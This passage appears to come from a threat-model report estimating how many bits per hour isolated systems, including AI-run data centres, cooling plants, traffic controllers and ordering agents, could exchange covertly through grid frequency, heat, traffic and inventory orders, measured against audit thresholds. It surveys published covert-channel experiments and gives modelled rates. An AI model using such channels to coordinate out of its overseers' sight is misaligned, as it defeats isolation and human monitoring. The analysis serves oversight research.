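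Because of the square law, a small sender's bit rate is disproportionately low. The London trial cluster of 96 processors draws perhaps 150 kilowatts. If software varied the cluster's demand by 40%, the swing would be 30 kilowatts either way, and the model gives roughly one bit every two months. The law applies to the total load that moves in step, so a hundred separate 1-megawatt loads following one command have the same effect as a single 100-megawatt load, although whoever commands them must already have some other way to reach them all.

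The choice of band has little effect on the bit rate. In the weak-signal formula, doubling W also roughly doubles N, so the two changes cancel out. Moving the whole band up or down also changes little, because the grid's inertia shrinks quick ripples and quick noise in the same proportion.

E and τ matter more. With the same noise, lowering the stored energy from 350 to 100 gigawatt-seconds raises the rate for a 10-megawatt swing from about 23 to about 230 bits per hour. Halving τ would halve the rate for a weak signal. The table is therefore accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

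The model also omits several factors that would lower the rate. Fast-acting batteries counteract the ripple, the receiver's meter has errors, and the two systems need to agree on the signal's timing and meaning. The sender may be unable to swing its full load every few seconds for hours without damaging equipment or neglecting its ordinary work. Other omissions could raise the rate. A receiver that forecasts demand well would remove some of the noise, and a network can resonate at certain frequencies, which amplifies the ripple.

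### Signals that engineers have sent on purpose

Evidence from experiments and working systems ranges from a single wall socket to a national grid. At the small end, *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov et al., 2018) showed that software on an ordinary computer can send data into a building's wiring by varying the processor's workload. A sensor on the computer's power cable picked up 1,000 bits per second, or 3.6 million bits per hour. At the building's main electrical panel, the rate fell to 10 bits per second, or 36,000 per hour.

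The data rate thus fell by a factor of a hundred over a few dozen metres of shared wiring. The receiver also had a purpose-made probe clamped around the right cable, which an isolated controller would usually lack. The signals were much faster than the frequency changes discussed above, and higher frequencies weaken more quickly with distance. PowerHammer therefore shows what two systems in one building might achieve with good sensors, but not what they could achieve across a city.

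Small direct-current networks are nearly as favourable. A microgrid is a local network that can run without the main grid, such as a few solar panels, batteries and loads on one shared line. Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and colleagues (2015), in *Power Talk*, proposed that the units' power converters communicate by slightly changing the voltage of that line, so that the microgrid's operation would not depend critically on an external communication network. In simulation, the line settles within milliseconds of a change. A follow-up paper, *Multiuser Communication through Power Talk in DC MicroGrids* (Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and colleagues, 2015), used 10-millisecond time slots and found that 1 millisecond could be enough. At one bit per slot, that is 100 to 1,000 bits per second, or 360,000 to 3.6 million bits per hour. These modelled rates leave out the time the units spend recalibrating.

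Receivers have to recalibrate because the main disturbance comes from customers switching loads on and off. Each switch shifts the line's voltage, so every receiver has to re-estimate which voltage corresponds to each signal level. This happens rarely on a line with few loads but constantly on a national grid.

The follow-up paper also found a limit that applies to any shared physical quantity. When three units transmit at once, each can work out the sum of what the other two sent, but not which of them sent what. Grid frequency combines contributions in the same way, so several systems communicating through it would have to take turns, dividing an already small number of bits among them.

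Utilities have sent signals over their own wires since the early days of public electricity. In ripple control, a utility adds a tone of a few hundred hertz to the mains to switch water heaters, street lights and similar loads. Slides presented at ACSAC, a computer security conference, give its speed as about 10 symbols per second over about 50 km, which would be 36,000 bits per hour at one bit per symbol. Real systems sacrifice much of this speed for reliability. A reader's comment under Hackaday's *Decabit or the Conspiracy Theory that Wasn't* (2016) describes one type that takes 6.6 seconds to send one of 252 commands. Each command carries about 8 bits, so the rate is about 4,400 bits per hour, though a reader's comment is weak evidence.

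Another commercial system, TWACS, reads meters and controls equipment along a single distribution line. Douglass and colleagues give its rate as 100 bits per second, or 360,000 per hour. They also mention utility systems that run at only 0.001 bits per second, or 3.6 per hour.

All of these systems use dedicated transmitters and cover a limited area. Engineers have also demonstrated signalling through the grid's frequency, which reaches every socket. In Project Samuel, which ran from 2014 to 2016, Reactive Technologies, National Grid and the energy company SSE tested a way to send instructions to appliances through Britain's grid frequency. Engineer Live's *UK firm achieves a world first in smart grid innovation* quotes a National Grid director as saying that the data had travelled long distances and passed through transformers. EPRI's *Project Samuel* lists the work as a completed field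 deployment, but neither account gives a bit rate.

In *Ripples in the Pond*, Götte, Katzir and Scheuermann (2022) propose an emergency broadcast channel for utilities to use if attackers take over large numbers of smart meters and appliances. The operator would vary a large load, every meter would detect the resulting change in grid frequency, and a "safety reset" would cut the devices off from the attackers. They ran simulations based on measured grid noise, then tested a prototype receiver on simulated mains waveforms. The ACSAC slides report 7.5 seconds per bit, or 480 bits per hour, and about 15 minutes for a complete reset command. The rate is modelled, because nobody modulated a real grid.

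In the British estimate, 480 bits per hour requires a swing of at least 33 megawatts. This puts the rate from *Ripples in the Pond* between the 10- and 100-megawatt rows of the table, a reassuring agreement given how different the two methods are. The command lasts fifteen minutes at 7.5 seconds per bit, so it contains about 120 bits. This is far more than a yes or no requires, because each meter has to verify that the command is genuine before acting on it.

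Grid operators already change the mains frequency deliberately, though very slowly. Clocks that count mains cycles drift when the frequency runs slightly high or low. To correct them, operators in continental Europe sometimes move the target from 50 hertz to 49.99 or 50.01 for up to 24 hours, as Douglass and colleagues describe. As an illustration, a daily choice among these three targets carries about 1.6 bits, or 0.07 bits per hour. Anyone on the continent with a decent frequency meter can tell which target is in use.

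PhyCo, a 2014 study by Garcia and colleagues, looked at line flows instead of frequency. The researchers connected real industrial controllers to a realistic simulated grid and found that two compromised controllers, miles apart, could exchange information by changing line loads. They concluded that security measures that protect only explicit communications leave this path open. Because the grid was simulated, the study does not establish how many bits per hour would get through the noise on a real network.

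| Path | Reach | Bits per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHammer, at the computer's cable | One socket | 3,600,000 | Measured |
| PowerHammer, at the main panel | One building | 36,000 | Measured |
| Power talk | One small DC network | 360,000 to 3,600,000 | Modelled |
| Ripple control | About 50 km | Up to 36,000 | Illustrative, from the symbol rate |
| *Ripples in the Pond* | A whole grid | 480 | Modelled |
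| British estimate, 10 MW swing | A whole grid | About 70 | Illustrative |

### A faulty turbine in Florida

In January 2019, a broken connection in Florida showed how far one machine's effects can travel. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grids, describes the event in *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019). The Eastern Interconnection is the synchronous grid that covers most of the eastern half of the continent.

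A steam turbine at a gas-fired plant had a control system that compared the steam going in with the electricity coming out. When a voltage measurement failed, the control system wrongly calculated that output had collapsed and shut the steam valves to protect the turbine. The real output then dropped, the apparent mismatch disappeared and the valves reopened. The measurement was still wrong, so the cycle repeated about every four seconds for nearly 18 minutes, and the turbine's output swung by about 200 megawatts from peak to trough.

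Instruments throughout the interconnection recorded the oscillation. In New England, well over 1,500 km away, power flows swung by about 50 megawatts. Some power plants oscillated in response to the changes in frequency and voltage, and their staff phoned grid operators to ask what was happening.

This natural experiment shows that a swing of 100 megawatts either way, the largest in the British table, can have effects across a continent. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The Eastern Interconnection has a natural mode of oscillation at close to one cycle every four seconds, and a disturbance in Florida excites that mode strongly. A swing of the same size at another frequency or in another place would probably have had a smaller effect in New England.

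Resonance can also keep a signal from fading steadily with distance. In NERC's data, the movement was largest in Miami, but it was slightly larger at a sensor in New York State than at one in coastal Virginia, which is much closer to Florida.

The event is little help in estimating bit rates, because the turbine repeated the same pattern about 270 times in 18 minutes, and the pattern was almost entirely predictable after the first few cycles. A distant observer could learn little more from it than that something had started and later stopped. Such a signal could trigger an action but couldn't carry a conversation.

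The 2019 event also shows how slowly operators can trace a source, even when nobody is trying to hide it. They noticed the oscillation fairly quickly, but their shared hotline was out of order. They had to call each other one at a time, and some passed on wrong information. Most of their software could not locate the source. Plant staff eventually shut the turbine down because its valves were behaving strangely, though they had not found the cause. Grid operators confirmed the source only several hours after the oscillation ended. NERC recommended better tools for detecting oscillations and finding their sources, so the 2019 event is not a reliable guide to how long a search would take today.

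### What AI data centres change

The largest AI data centres can change their electricity demand by tens of megawatts within seconds, which few customers could do in the past. These swings may be unintentional. When thousands of processors train one model, they all compute at the same time and then all wait for each other's results, so the whole site's power draw can rise and fall as they alternate between the two.

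This gives a potential sender much more control over the frequency. If the planned site in Virginia, at nearly 100 megawatts, could vary its demand by 40%, as the London cluster did, it would swing by 20 megawatts either way. On Britain's grid, such a swing could carry at most about 235 bits per hour by the model's estimate (illustrative). The Virginia site would use the Eastern Interconnection, which is far larger, so the rate there would be much lower. The calculation also assumes a swing every five seconds, much faster than the London software's 30-second cut.

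The same swings add noise to every other signal on the network. In the British model, the background variation in the band is equivalent to one load swinging by 26 megawatts either way. One uninvolved data centre whose load swung irregularly by that amount would double the noise and halve the rate of any weak signal. Three such sites would reduce the upper limit on the rate from about 70 bits per hour to about 18 for a 10-megawatt swing, and from about 1,400 to about 800 for a 100-megawatt swing (illustrative).

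The regularity of the swings matters as much as their size. A training job that repeats the same step every few seconds produces a steady rhythm, which a receiver can learn and subtract, as it can with the trading intervals. Swings from jobs that start, stop and stall unpredictably are harder to remove. Battery energy management systems have already put a similarly steady one-minute rhythm into grid frequency around the world, and it has grown substantially in the Nordic and British grids.

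Large swinging loads therefore make stronger signals possible but also add noise, which on balance favours large senders over small ones. Grid operators have reason to want the swings smoothed, because a load that happened to cycle at one of the network's natural frequencies could cause a repeat of the Florida event. Smoothing would remove some of the noise, but also some of the sender's ability to signal.

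A difference in size between the two senders also affects two-way exchange. Suppose a data centre can swing its power by 100 megawatts and the battery from the opening example by 10. In the British model, the data centre could send up to 1,400 bits per hour, but the battery could reply at no more than 70, and both would have to share the same band. The data centre could send a one-way trigger in seconds, but if a plan needed a page of English in reply, the battery would take almost two days to send it.

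## How many bits per hour can heat carry?

Heat carries information more slowly than grid frequency does, and over shorter distances. In published tests, separate machines sharing the air of a room have signalled at 1 to 40 bits per hour, while signals inside a single processor chip have exceeded 100,000 bits per hour. Most of that difference comes from how long the heated object takes to warm up and cool down.

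### Thermal inertia

The simplest model treats a room as one lump of material that leaks heat to surroundings at a fixed temperature T₀. If something in the room gives off P watts, the room's temperature T follows

H × dT/dt = P − (T − T₀)/R

H is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the lump by one degree. R is the thermal resistance, which is high in a well-insulated room. After a sudden change in P, the temperature moves about 63% of the way to its new level in a time τ = RH, called the time constant.

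If the heat source swings up and down at a frequency f, the temperature swings too, but by less than it would for a very slow change. The swing shrinks by a factor of √(1 + (2πfτ)²). At f = 1/(2πτ), half the signal power is left, and engineers commonly treat that frequency as the edge of the usable band. With that edge as W and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, Shannon's formula gives

C ≈ log₂(101) / (2πτ) ≈ 1.06 / τ

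or roughly one bit per time constant. A room with a τ of one hour carries about 1 bit per hour, and an object with a τ of five minutes carries about 13 (both illustrative). Run backwards, the same rule says that a channel passes 7.2 bits per hour, the suggested limit for session keys, once τ is below about 9 minutes. To pass 360, the old audit threshold, τ would have to be below about 11 seconds.

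This is a rule of thumb and not a bound, because changes faster than the band's edge still arrive, though weakened, and a receiver with a quiet sensor can use them. If the noise is equally strong at every frequency and the sender spreads its power optimally, the one-hour room carries 1.8 bits per hour at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. At a ratio of 10,000, it carries about 11, five times what the rule gives (illustrative).

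Real objects also rarely have a single lag. Bartolini, Miedl and Thiele (2016), in *On the Capacity of Thermal Covert Channels in Multicores*, measured a half-power frequency of 0.029 hertz on a phone processor. The rule gives about 700 bits per hour for that frequency, but they sent about 144,000 per hour through the processor, with under 1% of the bits wrong. They concluded that Shannon's formula with a single cut-off frequency was unsuitable for their chips, and instead summed the capacity over many narrow frequency bands.

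The rule can also overestimate the rate. A ratio of 100 means the sender moves the temperature ten times as far as the background does. The rule also assumes a sensor that can read small fractions of a degree and no thermostat counteracting the signal.

### Two computers side by side

Guri, Monitz and colleagues (2015) tested the case closest to two isolated systems in one room in *BitWhisper*. They placed two ordinary desktop computers next to each other, with no network between them. One ran a heavy workload to give off heat, and the other read its built-in temperature sensors. The paper reports 1 to 8 bits per hour at distances of 0 to 40 cm, in either direction but not both at once. In one demonstration, a heat signal from one computer made the other aim and fire a toy rocket launcher.

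The sensors read only in whole degrees, so they registered nothing until the receiving computer had warmed by a full degree. With the cases almost touching, that took three minutes, and a rise of four degrees took 26 minutes. Each extra centimetre of distance added about 20 seconds to the delay. At 30 to 35 cm the receiver never warmed by more than one degree, and beyond 40 cm it detected nothing.

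Layout affected the speed of heat transfer as much as distance did. With the pair on a table in the middle of the room instead of beside a wall, the first degree of warming took about 25 minutes because the warm exhaust drifted away. When one computer sat on top of the other, it took 5 minutes in one direction and 12 in the other. Even between identical machines side by side, heat transfer was faster in one direction because the hot parts are not in the centre of the case. Two AI systems would therefore need to measure their surroundings to work out how fast they could signal.

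The receiving computer's own workload is another source of error. Half an hour of writing, browsing and watching video did not change the air temperature inside the case, but the researchers expected an unusually heavy load to interfere. Running a large AI model is such a load, so tests on an office PC probably overstate how reliably an AI system's computer could receive heat signals.

Zander, Branch and Armitage (2009) studied a related channel in *Estimating the Capacity of Temperature-based Covert Channels*. A computer's workload warms its case, the warmth slightly changes the speed of its clock, and a second machine reads the clock over a network. Isolated systems have no such network, but the thermal part of the problem is the same. For two desktop PCs, the half-power frequency was about 0.00044 hertz, which implies a time constant of about six minutes. With measured noise, the modelled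 capacity was between 10.8 and 21.1 bits per hour.

Zander and colleagues describe these figures as upper bounds because they assumed a sender with full control of the processor and an otherwise idle machine. But they used a single cut-off frequency, so a better scheme might achieve higher rates. BitWhisper's rates are lower, as expected, because its heat had to cross from one case to another and change the reading of a much coarser sensor.

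### An air conditioner as the sender

A building's cooling system can change a room's temperature much more than a computer can. In *HVACKer*, Mirsky, Guri and Elovici (2017) used an air conditioner to signal to a desktop computer three metres away in a small office. The computer's temperature reading rose and fell by about 1.2 °C per minute. At 40 bits per hour, a 134-bit test message took about three and a half hours.

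That is 40 bits per hour. The paper's results section uses the right unit, but its introduction gives the figure as 40 bits per second. This must be a slip, because at that speed the whole message would have taken less than four seconds.

By the rule of thumb, 40 bits per hour needs a time constant of about a minute and a half, much shorter than one would expect for a room. This is probably because an air conditioner acts on the air first. The air in that office weighs about 100 kg, while the walls, floor and furniture weigh many tonnes, so the air can warm and cool several times before the heavy materials catch up in temperature.

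The evidence for such a specific number is thin. It comes from one room, one computer and one type of message, and the scenario assumes an office that is empty overnight. The channel also runs in only one direction. However, Mirsky and colleagues did not try to find the maximum rate and expected that faster rates were possible.

### Inside one chip

Thermal channels inside a processor are thousands of times faster because the heated mass is tiny. The silicon beneath one core weighs a few tens of milligrams. *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms* (Masti, Rai and colleagues, 2015) found that a busy core warmed by 5 °C in 25 milliseconds.

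Masti and colleagues report 12.5 bits per second, or 45,000 per hour, between two programs that take turns on the same core, and 0.33 bits per second, or about 1,200 per hour, between neighbouring cores. Both figures look too low. Their error-correcting code sends seven bits for every four bits of data, which leaves 57% of the raw rate, but they calculated the figures as if it left only 25%. The corrected rates would be about 103,000 and 2,700 bits per hour, although the code would not have removed every error. *Thermal-Aware 3D Design for Side-Channel Information Leakage* (2025) still quotes the original 12.5 bits per second.

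Bartolini and colleagues did better with a more careful scheme, sending 45 bits per second on the same core and 5 between neighbouring cores. They estimated capacities of about 300 bits per second (1.08 million per hour) on the same core and 50 bits per second (180,000 per hour) between neighbours.

| Path | Distance | Bits per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two desktop PCs (*BitWhisper*) | 0 to 40 cm | 1 to 8 | Measured |
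| One PC, read through its clock (Zander and colleagues) | One case | 10.8 to 21.1 | Modelled, from measured noise |
| Air conditioner to PC (*HVACKer*) | 3 m | 40 | Measured |
| Neighbouring cores (Bartolini and colleagues) | Millimetres | 18,000 | Measured |
| Same core (Bartolini and colleagues) | None | 162,000 | Measured |

Every rate between separate machines is far below 360 bits per hour. The air conditioner is the fastest at 40 bits per hour, which is a ninth of that figure but more than five times the 7.2 threshold. BitWhisper only just passes 7.2 at its best. A page of English would take about three days to send at 40 bits per hour and four months at 1.

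The chip rates are above both lines, but they apply only to programs that share a processor. That could include two AI systems rented out on the same server, but not a data centre and a battery hundreds of kilometres away.

### Weather, people and thermostats

Outdoor temperature mostly changes over hours, and a receiver can subtract a slow trend. In Zander and colleagues' nighttime data, the temperature inside the computer followed the room's exactly, staying about three degrees higher, and they removed that drift before calculating the noise. Weather therefore interferes most with the slowest channels, such as a heavy building with a time constant of many hours. Sun through a window or a gust through an open door is harder to remove, because it acts within minutes.

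People are a less predictable source. A seated adult gives off roughly 100 watts, close to the output of a desktop processor at full load, so somebody sitting down beside the receiver can resemble a signal. Zander and colleagues measured more noise by day, when a person and two busy computers were close to the test machine. One PC's capacity fell from 21.1 bits per hour at night to 16.4 by day, and the other's fell from 15.4 to 10.8. By Shannon's formula, those drops mean that noise power rose seven- or eightfold. Capacity fell by less than a third because the signal was still far stronger than the noise.

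Thermostats counteract the signal, much as automatic controls do on the grid. They cancel slow temperature changes almost completely but cannot keep up with fast ones, so they limit the usable band at low frequencies, while thermal inertia limits it at high frequencies. A simple thermostat that switches the cooling on and off also makes the temperature rise and fall every ten or twenty minutes, which is in the middle of the band that a signal carried by a whole room's temperature would use.

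This matters less when the control is predictable. The second PC in the 2009 study had a fan that sped up with temperature, which made its signal almost ten times smaller, yet its capacity was only about 30% lower than the other machine's. When Bartolini and colleagues switched their laptop's fan from a fixed speed to automatic, the channel became chaotic and their scheme stopped working. A receiver can allow for a fan that always weakens the signal by the same amount, but it cannot easily do so when the fan keeps changing how the chip responds to heat.

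A thermostat does not remove all trace of the sender's signal, either. If a computer gives off more heat and the room stays at 22 °C, the cooling system must be working harder. A thermometer cannot detect that change, but the cooling system's own controller can.

### When the sender runs the cooling plant

AI software already controls the cooling at some data centres, where it can change temperatures much more than a single processor can. *Energy-Efficient and Thermal-Aware Resource Management for Heterogeneous Datacenters* (2014) models the temperature of the air entering a server as the temperature of the air from the cooling plant plus a small contribution from every server in the room, because some hot exhaust returns to the intakes. A change in the supply temperature therefore reaches every server in full, whereas a processor controls only part of one server's small contribution.

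The plant could send the same signal to thousands of servers at once, but only slowly. Suppose it can move the supply air by 1 °C, the background variation is 0.1 °C, and the plant's pipes and chilled water give it a time constant of 15 minutes. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 100 and the rate is about 4 bits per hour (illustrative), a tenth of what the office air conditioner achieved. By the rule of thumb, raising the ratio to 10,000 would only double the rate, and it would require a swing of 10 °C, which could push servers past their safe temperature.

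Replies could travel the other way, since a cooling controller has to track the heat the computers give off.

Two tenants of one data centre are in a weaker position, because neither controls the plant. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021), a survey of security threats, describes how extra heat from one tenant can warm the air entering other servers and even overload the shared cooling. It also notes that sensors on a chip do not show the temperature of the incoming air, so a receiver may need access to other sensors. Thermal coupling between servers also varies greatly with position. *Thermal Prediction for Efficient Energy Management of Clouds using Machine Learning* (2020) found that intake temperatures differed by up to 9 °C between machines with similar cooling settings. This suggests that some pairs of servers share much more air than others, although a constant difference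 is not itself noise.

Nobody appears to have published a bit rate for this case. Mirsky and colleagues said in 2017 that they planned to repeat their experiment in a server farm, but the published rates for rooms and racks date from 2017 or earlier.

This illustrative estimate assumes a time constant of two minutes, which is plausible because the air in a rack changes within seconds but the metal parts of the servers react more slowly. If one tenant's heat dominated the air reaching the other, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the rate would be about 32 bits per hour. At a ratio of 1, it would be about 5 bits per hour. At 0.01, which is more realistic for two racks on opposite sides of a busy hall, it would be about 0.07 bits per hour, or one bit every 15 hours. Operators try to keep hot exhaust away from the cold intakes because recirculated heat makes cooling more expensive, and the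 better they succeed, the closer the rate will be to the bottom of this range.

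## How many bits per hour can road traffic and inventories carry?

Nobody appears to have measured the rate of deliberate signalling through road traffic, so the traffic figures here come from models, as do the inventory figures. A controller could send roughly 5 bits per hour by making small changes to the green times at one junction. A retailer's ordering software could send about 20 bits a day, or 0.8 bits per hour, by slightly changing its orders for 1,000 items. Both estimates are illustrative, and reasonable changes to the assumptions can move either by a factor of ten.

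The closest thing to a measurement is in *Geographically-aware Transformer-based Traffic Forecasting for Urban Motorway Digital Twins* (Kušić, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026). The paper uses 19 days of five-minute traffic counts from 14 motorway sensors in Geneva to calculate the mutual information between pairs of sensors. Mutual information is how much one reading reveals about another, and capacity is the highest mutual information a sender could achieve. The calculated values ranged from 0.17 to 1.61, in a unit the paper does not state.

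The 1.61 figure can't simply be multiplied by the twelve readings in an hour to get a rate of about 19 bits per hour. Much of the information the sensors share probably reflects the daily rhythm of commuting, which is predictable and not a message anyone sent. Successive readings resemble each other, so each one adds less than a full reading's worth of information. The values are also rough. One pair of sensors appears twice in the results, at 1.61 and at 0.57, although mutual information is by definition the same in both directions. The study does show that traffic at one place depends on traffic at several others, including some that are not directly upstream.

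### A queue as a timing channel

Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, worked out how much information a sender can convey through the timing of arrivals at a queue. An example is a toll booth that serves one car at a time, in order of arrival. The sender decides when each car arrives, and the receiver sees only when each car leaves. The booth takes a random amount of time to serve each car, which blurs the sender's timing pattern.

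In the case they solved exactly, service times follow an exponential distribution. This means that a car's chance of leaving in the next second is the same however long it has already been at the booth. If the booth can serve μ cars per hour and the sender sends λ per hour, the capacity is

C(λ) = λ ln(μ/λ)

in nats per hour. A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2, and it equals about 1.44 bits.

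Sending more cars gives the receiver more events to time, but it also lengthens the queue. If cars are always waiting, their exit times depend only on the booth and carry no information about when they arrived, which is why the formula gives zero when λ equals μ. The formula reaches its maximum, μ/e nats per hour, when λ = μ/e, where e is about 2.718. At that arrival rate, the booth is idle 63% of the time and each car carries one nat. A lane that can discharge 1,800 vehicles per hour (an assumed figure) would carry 662 nats, or about 955 bits, per hour.

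This figure comes from a model, and real roads could carry more or less. They will usually carry far less because no sender controls every car's arrival time. Sundaresan and Verdú (2006), in *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels*, studied the case where unrelated cars join the stream after the booth and the receiver cannot tell them from the sender's cars. The ceiling falls by about a third if unrelated cars join at a tenth of the booth's service rate, and by nearly two thirds if they join at half the service rate.

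However, exponential service times are the worst case, as Anantharam and Verdú proved that no other distribution with the same average gives a lower capacity. In a conference paper of the same title, Anantharam and Verdú (1994) had compared the exponential distribution's role to that of Gaussian noise, the bell-shaped noise in Shannon's formula for ordinary channels. If the booth took exactly two seconds per car, cars could leave in exactly the pattern in which they arrived, and only clock accuracy would limit the rate. Drivers who leave a queue at a green light keep fairly regular gaps, so they would blur a pattern less than the exponential model assumes.

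The theorem also assumes a single server and independent service times, whereas drivers change lanes and react to one another. Sundaresan and Verdú (2000), in *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels*, showed that even without independence, a receiver designed for the exponential case can still achieve μ/e as long as the statistics of the service times stay steady. Adding servers, like adding lanes, can raise the capacity, and with unlimited servers it becomes infinite. Letting the sender watch the exits does not raise the capacity of an exponential server, but Aptel and Tchamkerten (2017), in *Bits Through Queues With Feedback*, proved that it does for some others, including one whose service times are spread evenly between zero and a maximum.

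A receiver whose own vehicles share a queue with the sender's can read the signal from their delays, without a roadside sensor. In *A Covert Queueing Channel in FCFS Schedulers*, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2017) studied two computer users whose data packets share one first-come-first-served queue. One user can infer how much the other is sending from the delays to its own packets, and this channel has a capacity of 0.8114 bits per time slot. Two delivery fleets using the same toll lane could signal in a similar way, but they could approach that rate only if their vehicles together filled the lane. A third user's packets add noise because the receiver can count them but cannot tell them apart from the sender's.

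The table applies these results to a lane that discharges 1,800 vehicles per hour, or one every two seconds.

| Queue model | Bits per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential server, sender times every arrival | 955 | Modelled (theorem) |
| Same, plus 180 unrelated vehicles per hour | 545 to 650 | Modelled (simulation and upper bound) |
| Same, plus 900 unrelated vehicles per hour | 235 to 345 | Modelled (simulation and upper bound) |
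| Two exponential servers in series | 600 to 955 | Modelled (simulation and upper bound) |
| Two users filling one regular queue | 1,460 | Modelled (theorem) |

The simulated rates rest on a conjecture about how the averages behave over long periods, which Sundaresan and Verdú did not prove.

A traffic light can only hold back cars that arrive. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival and Modified Service Times*, by Ferrante, Quek and Win, analyses a sender with this limitation. Packets arrive at random, and the sender adds a delay to each. The capacity is still μ/e, but to reach it the sender must keep the queue almost always busy and let it grow without limit, which no street has room for. The sender also chooses a separate delay for every packet, while a traffic light holds back or releases whole groups of cars.

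### Changing only the green time

A more realistic sender can make a green phase slightly longer or shorter, which changes how many vehicles cross during that cycle. Suppose a full cycle takes 90 seconds, or 40 an hour, and 20 vehicles cross in an average cycle. If vehicles arrive at random, the count has a variance of 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 vehicles. Suppose also that the sender can shift the count by 2 vehicles either way, which takes about four seconds of green time, and that the receiver counts perfectly. All of these numbers are assumptions.

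The signal power is then 2² = 4 and the noise power is 20, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2. Each cycle is one reading and carries ½ log₂(1.2), or about 0.13 bits, so forty cycles carry about 5 bits per hour. The method used for the grid gives a time of about 70 minutes to send a single yes-or-no signal with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error.

The next table gives illustrative rates in bits per hour. It varies the size of the shift and the standard error of the receiver's count, in vehicles per cycle.

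| Shift either way | Perfect count | Error of 2 vehicles | Error of 5 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vehicle | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 vehicles | 5.3 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 vehicles | 17 | 15 | 8.8 |

An error of 2 vehicles makes little difference because random arrivals already vary the count by more than twice as much. Doubling the shift at least triples the rate. But a shift of 4 vehicles changes the flow by a fifth, and drivers on the side roads would wait correspondingly longer or shorter.

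The estimate depends most on the assumption that cars arrive at random. At a busy junction where cars are always waiting, the number that cross depends mainly on the length of the green phase. If the count then varies by chance by only 1 vehicle per cycle, a shift of 2 vehicles carries about 46 bits per hour when the detector counts perfectly. Detector error becomes important here, and an error of 2 vehicles cuts the rate to about 17 bits per hour (illustrative). A congested road can therefore be a better channel than a quiet one, until the road beyond the junction fills up and cars cannot leave.

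A receiver can also reduce the noise by reading a second counter before the junction and comparing the two counts, which removes most of the random variation in arrivals. In an illustrative case with an error of 2 vehicles at each counter, the rate rises from 4.4 to about 12 bits per hour. Forecasts can also reduce the noise. At one Geneva site, Kušić and colleagues cut the root mean square error of a 24-hour forecast from 451 to 256 vehicles per hour by adding data from the most informative other sensors. This reduces the power of the unexplained variation to about a third, which would roughly triple a weak signal's capacity.

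Other features of traffic reduce the rate. The controller cannot create vehicles, so vehicles it holds back in one cycle arrive in the next, and it cannot keep the count high for long. Groups of cars also spread out as they travel, and some cars turn off. Each further junction regroups the rest, so a receiver several junctions away would find a much weaker pattern.

A city system may control many junctions at once. If 100 junctions each carried 5 bits per hour and the receiver could count vehicles at all of them, the total would be about 500 bits per hour, above the old audit threshold of 360. But neighbouring junctions share cars, so their counts are not independent and the true total would be lower.

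### Small changes to many orders

Adding up many weak signals matters even more for inventories, where each signal is tiny. For example, a retailer's software might order every item from a supplier once a day. Daily demand for an item has a standard deviation of 30 units, and the order follows demand. The software can add or subtract 5 units without running short or overfilling the shelves. These figures are also assumptions.

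The signal-to-noise ratio is 25/900, or about 0.028, so one order carries about 0.02 bits, which is less than 0.001 bits per hour. Sending a reliable yes-or-no signal through a single item would take about 340 days.

If demand for 1,000 items varies independently, their capacities add up to about 20 bits a day, or 0.8 bits per hour. A page of English would still take five months. A yes-or-no signal would arrive within one day, with less than one error in ten million (illustrative), because the supplier can combine the evidence from every item. Each item's orders would still shift by only a sixth of their normal variation.

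Real demand is correlated across items because a public holiday or a cold week moves sales of many items together. Suppose every pair of items has a correlation of 0.1. When the supplier adds up the orders, the independent variation largely cancels, but the shared variation does not. The variance of the total is then about 100 times what it would be with independent demand, so the 1,000 items are equivalent to only about 10 independent ones. A yes-or-no signal that moves all the orders in the same direction would take about five weeks instead of one day.

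How much correlation lowers the rate depends on what the supplier can see.

| What the supplier knows | Independent demand, bits per hour | Correlation of 0.1, bits per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every item's order and how demand moves together | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Only the total order | 0.1 | 0.007 |

If the supplier knows every correlation between items, correlation slightly raises the rate, because the supplier can estimate the shared movement from all the items and subtract it. But 1,000 items form nearly half a million pairs, and a year of daily orders provides only 365 observations. A supplier could estimate a few broad patterns, such as seasons and promotions, but not every correlation. Its actual rate would probably fall between the rates in the two rows.

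### What the bullwhip effect does to a signal

An order may pass through a wholesaler and a distributor before it affects a factory. Each firm places its own orders, and swings in order size tend to grow along the way, which is called the bullwhip effect. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) gives the example of a British dairy product whose production orders had 7.68 times the variance of the retailer's demand.

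Firms weaken a signal when their own decisions add unrelated variation. Amplification alone would not weaken it, because if every firm exactly doubled each swing, the deliberate shift and the chance variation would both double, leaving the signal-to-noise ratio the same. In the dairy example, the 1,000-item channel would stay at 0.8 bits per hour if the extra variance were pure amplification, but would fall to about 0.1 if all of it were unrelated noise and the signal did not grow (illustrative).

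AI agents add noise to the orders they pass along a supply chain. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play the four roles in the Beer Game, a supply chain simulation with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. The setting resembles the isolated systems discussed here because the players can communicate only through orders and shipments, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Long and colleagues ran the game 30 times with the small model Qwen-3 4B and identical customer demand. The retailer's orders varied little between runs, the wholesaler's varied much more, and those of the distributor and factory varied most. The differences between runs grew as each game went on.

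Since demand was the same every time, this variation came from the agents. Even a factory that knew customer demand perfectly would face it. Taking a majority vote over 10 or 100 answers for each order did not remove the variation, which Long and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of a stable ordering policy. Training the agents on the performance of the whole chain reduced it. More reliable agents would therefore also make orders a less noisy channel, as an unintended side effect.

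When Long and colleagues told every agent the current customer demand, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. This suggests that orders alone had conveyed demand rather poorly, even though every agent had a reason to interpret them well.

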